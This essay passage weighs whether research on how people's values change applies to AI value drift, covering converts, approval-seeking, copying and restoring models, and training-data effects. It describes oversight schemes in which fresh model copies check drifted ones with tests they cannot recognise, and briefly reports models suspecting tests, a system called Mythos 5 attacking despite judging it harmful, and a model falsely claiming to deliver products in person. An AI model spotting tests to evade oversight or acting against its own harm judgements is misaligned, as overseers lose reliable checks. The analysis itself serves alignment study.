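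People's limits may also make their values look steadier than they are. Armstrong argued in an online exchange with Turner that people can't alter themselves much, and that they call whatever stays the same "our values". He thinks they would probably lose much of what they now care about if they could rewrite themselves and become far more intelligent. Turner asked whether Armstrong really expected him to take a pill that left almost nothing of his present values, if he could choose among pills that changed his values in any way and knew exactly what each would do.

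Armstrong agreed that this was the wrong way to put his point and offered contraception as a better example. People used to want sex and children more or less together. Once they could have one without the other, many did, and most now think their true values survived. Armstrong suspects that people surveyed before contraception would have been much more divided about this.

Both may be right. Turner's pills involve a deliberate choice with perfect foresight, which is where goal preservation works best. Contraception changed what people could do, and their priorities shifted without anyone choosing new ones. An AI whose abilities grow quickly may face many such situations in a short time, so human stability is probably an optimistic guide to how stable its values will be.

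### Bodies and rewards

Herd suspects that people may keep a goal such as helping others only because their brains go on rewarding it, for example with a spike of dopamine when they make someone happy. If so, the former Christian's kindness gets a little reinforcement every time he acts on it. A language model whose weights stay fixed after release gets no such reinforcement, and a system that kept learning would get only what its developers had arranged. Herd also worries that copying the human reward might be unsafe, because a powerful AI with it could fill the universe with simulations of happy people.

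*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay from the research organization Forethought, lists four common causes of change in what people want: social pressure, new information or arguments, ageing, and physical conditions such as starvation. The last two are bodily and don't apply to an AI.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) holds that a body gives an agent something to lose, and continuity over time lets those stakes build up into a history. Values can still come from other people, as human values do. But a real value should affect what the agent notices, plans and does in many situations, and persist when nobody is there to approve. This is a useful test for an AI, whether or not passing it requires a body. Mythos 5 did badly on it because its judgement that an attack would be harmful hardly affected whether it attacked.

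*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) may be right to conclude that current AI systems have only "acquired preferences", because users supply their goals and training shapes their answers to suit people. But a value's origin is a poor guide to how long it will last. The former Christian still has the concern for the poor that he acquired from a church, and the models that Liu and colleagues trained acquired political leanings that were sometimes very hard to remove.

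### Approval and company

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) tries to explain why people accept changes in their values so readily. He thinks the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward", which makes a person feel good when a friend seems pleased with her and, eventually, when she only imagines the friend's reaction. So she comes to want the kinds of desires that her friends and idols would admire. If they admire people who change, nothing in this mechanism protects her old values. Byrnes's joke "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed" illustrates how much people's judgment of a change in values depends on who changed.

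The brain circuit behind Approval Reward is hypothetical, but the idea fits the converts who made friends in a group before they accepted its beliefs. It also predicts that an AI without Approval Reward would want to keep its goals, and that reflection would mostly make it better at pursuing them. An AI with something like it might change as much as people do when they reflect, or more, because it could modify itself more easily. Studies of converts would therefore be a poor guide to the first kind of AI but a fairly good guide to the second. Today's language models show some of this behavior because they imitate people, and Byrnes doesn't know whether it will last as the models become more powerful.

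Other people also enforce a person's values. *Alignment is social* describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Societies' solutions to this problem largely don't apply to AI systems, which *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes as unconstrained by social norms and institutions.

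It is unclear how much people need this outside pressure. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents an argument between Byrnes's pessimistic and optimistic sides. The pessimist thinks people's behavior deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so they need at least an occasional risk of getting caught to stay decent. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". The optimist adds that if people do need occasional contact with reality, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an AI. One politician is weak evidence, especially since he had colleagues and a family throughout.

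Company can cause drift as well as correct it. Parishioners who befriend a newcomer would notice if she became cruel, but they also draw her towards their values. An AI without company has neither influence. If its only company is copies of itself, they may influence it without correcting it, as when two copies of Claude led each other into cosmic gratitude. For a system that works quickly and mostly out of sight, having no one to object is probably a larger problem than social pressure.

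### Copying and restoring

Developers can save an AI's values, which is the strongest reason to expect them to be more stable than human ones. *AGI and Lock-in* considers AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and examines how an institution could keep such systems loyal to its original goals for a very long time. For each important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and give it only the information it needed. The institution could also give several copies the same arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, it would know that something other than the arguments' merits had influenced them.

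The essay also suggests giving a less-informed copy an honest summary of what a more experienced copy now wants. If the less-informed copy objects that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the more experienced copy has probably drifted. For the lawyer, this would mean telling her earlier self on the first evening, "You will sleep well, and you will stop minding when your clients lose." Nobody can do that, and her old diary doesn't contain her response.

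Copies can also vote. Suppose each of nine copies has an independent 10% chance of drifting. The chance that at least five drift is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. But copies are rarely independent, because they share weaknesses. If there is a 2% chance that they meet an argument that corrupts them all, the vote will fail at least 2% of the time, however many copies take part.

Restoring a system also erases what it has learned, so the essay proposes that fresher copies supervise the experienced ones on long tasks. The supervisors would need tests that the experienced copies couldn't recognize, which may be difficult, given how often Anthropic's later models suspected they were being tested. Carlsmith would also rather developers tested an AI at a fixed level of ability and then gave it more responsibility, without changing both at once. He compares this to having a digital copy of someone's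 brain. Developers could get to know that person well before giving him an important job, but they would be foolish to give him an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day he started.

According to the essay, it is more likely than not that a determined institution could practically eliminate drift from within. This is a claim about what is possible, and it assumes that someone has already worked out how to give an AI the intended values. An institution that feared drift enough could also shield its systems from any argument that might change their minds, even if this halted progress in philosophy. This would be like returning the man who learned to care about foreigners to age twenty every morning, so that he lost what he had learned. If the systems can suffer, resetting and testing them may also wrong them, a problem the essay raises but doesn't try to solve.

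### Human stories in the training data

A language model can resemble a changing person because it was trained on text about many such people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn in pre-training to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Some of the human material still appears in the assistant's behavior. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

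A model can claim to be wearing a blazer because people write such things, and it could claim a conversion for the same reason. Human writing is full of people who were lost, saw the truth and became new, and a model asked to make itself happier may continue that story because it is common in its training data. Its account would then be no evidence that anything in the model had changed. But the story could also affect what the model does next, since the assistant's behavior depends partly on what the model predicts such a character would do.

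In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that text about AI in a model's training data can change how the model behaves. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More documents about misbehavior made the models misbehave more, and more documents about good behavior reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

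Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of stories of awakening, by pre-training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without those stories, then letting two copies of each model talk freely to each other. If only the copies of the first model ended up writing about cosmic unity, the stories would be the likely cause, and the conversations would resemble human writing about awakening rather than awakening itself.

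People and models also imitate in different ways. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes observes that a person is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and less likely if someone she despises does. Pre-training makes a model imitate text without any desire to be like the people who wrote it. A convert who adopts her friends' values and a model that picks up another model's politics may therefore change in similar ways for different reasons. A friend outside the church could help protect the convert from this change, but would not protect the model.

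Byrnes also expects imitation to matter less as developers train models more heavily to succeed at tasks, and to play no part in the "brain-like" AI he thinks will eventually replace these models. If he is right, evidence about people applies better to current models than it will to later ones.

### Who is missing from the human studies

The human evidence also has gaps, because most of it comes from people who chose a practice and stayed with it. Someone who quit meditating after a breakdown may not answer a survey about meditation, and someone in hospital almost certainly won't. This bias can make some kinds of change look rarer than they are, but not every kind.

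Suppose 1,000 people take up a practice. It badly distresses 100 of them, another 100 painlessly lose a value they would have wanted to keep, and the other 800 have neither problem. Distress makes people leave and contentment makes them stay, so after five years only 10 of the first group remain, along with 80 of the second and 310 of the third. A survey that detected every case among these 400 would find distress in 2.5% and lost values in 20%, although each affected 10% of those who started. A real survey would miss most of the lost values unless someone had recorded what these people cared about at the beginning. These numbers are invented, but dropout and the lack of a starting record could easily distort the same study.

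Researchers who look for people in difficulty, as Lindahl and colleagues did, will overrepresent bad outcomes. People who volunteer to change may have been about to change anyway, which is one explanation for the improvement among people on Krämer and colleagues' waiting list. Few AI systems volunteer to be trained, so the closest human parallel to ordinary training may be the Filipino households whose communities received religious lessons by lottery.

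With AI, researchers can test every version of a model, including the ones that went wrong. But developers usually release only the versions they like, and researchers are more likely to publish a paper about a dramatic failure than about a model that stayed the same. Studying released models is therefore a little like studying only the people who kept meditating, while papers on misbehaving models are a little like interviews with meditators who had problems with the practice.

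### Whether people are the right evidence at all

In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope argued that AI researchers neglect their best source of evidence, which is people. Each person is a learning system that came to care about things in the world, so some mechanism must make this happen, and researchers can study it. They think the usual explanation, that evolution selected for kindness, doesn't explain how one child comes to be kind. For example, most children learn to love their families, even though genes can't specify who those families will be.

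Critics in the online discussion doubted that the mechanisms would carry over to AI. They argued that people may treat each other decently because they have roughly equal power, and that someone who could always destroy his opponents might never learn to. Defenders replied that parents love children who are entirely in their power, and that some people care deeply about animals. They also compared human kindness to flight, because the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that lift far more than any bird can.

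*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, also treats people as the best available comparison, but is much more pessimistic. Humans are the only known generally intelligent agents, and they deceive each other, adopt strange ideologies and fight over tiny differences in values. The essay predicts that later AI will do the same, and dismisses language models as a different kind of system that would be safe at any size. A commenter called this overstated, since we can still learn something from careful experiments on current models. The author conceded that the title might be too strong but mostly stood by the argument. The Mythos 5 incident has since made it much harder to treat language models as inherently harmless.

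Pope and Turner have the better argument about mechanisms, because one case of a learning system that came to care about others is enough to show that it can happen. But the studies of meditators, converts and therapy clients mostly measure outcomes, such as a rise in benevolence or a fall in anxiety, and seldom show how those changes happened. Even someone who fully accepts Pope and Turner's argument would need studies unlike most of the existing ones, perhaps more like Rokeach's experiment, which deliberately changed a value and tested what caused the change.

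### Which findings carry over

The finding that self-report misleads depends only on the assumption that an agent can learn to talk about a value separately from learning to act on it. This is true of both a convert who picks up the language of her church and a language model, even though their reasons for talking this way are different.

The rule that whoever makes a change shouldn't judge it also requires few assumptions. It applies to any agent whose standards can change along with its values, including a therapist's client or a model grading its own prompt. Saved weights also give an AI a better record of its starting point than any person has.

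Herd's explanation of how concern for others outlives a faith applies to an AI only if the AI learns in a way that lets a means become valuable in itself, and if something keeps supporting the value once the original reason is gone. Some future systems that learn continually may meet these conditions, but a model whose weights are frozen probably does not.

Estimates of how often and how far people's values change need the most assumptions to apply to AI. To apply the rise in benevolence among Hong Kong converts to a model, we would have to assume similar starting values, a similar wish for approval, similar teaching and a comparable way of measuring the result. We would also need to know how much training corresponds to three years of a person's life, and we have no way to convert one into the other.
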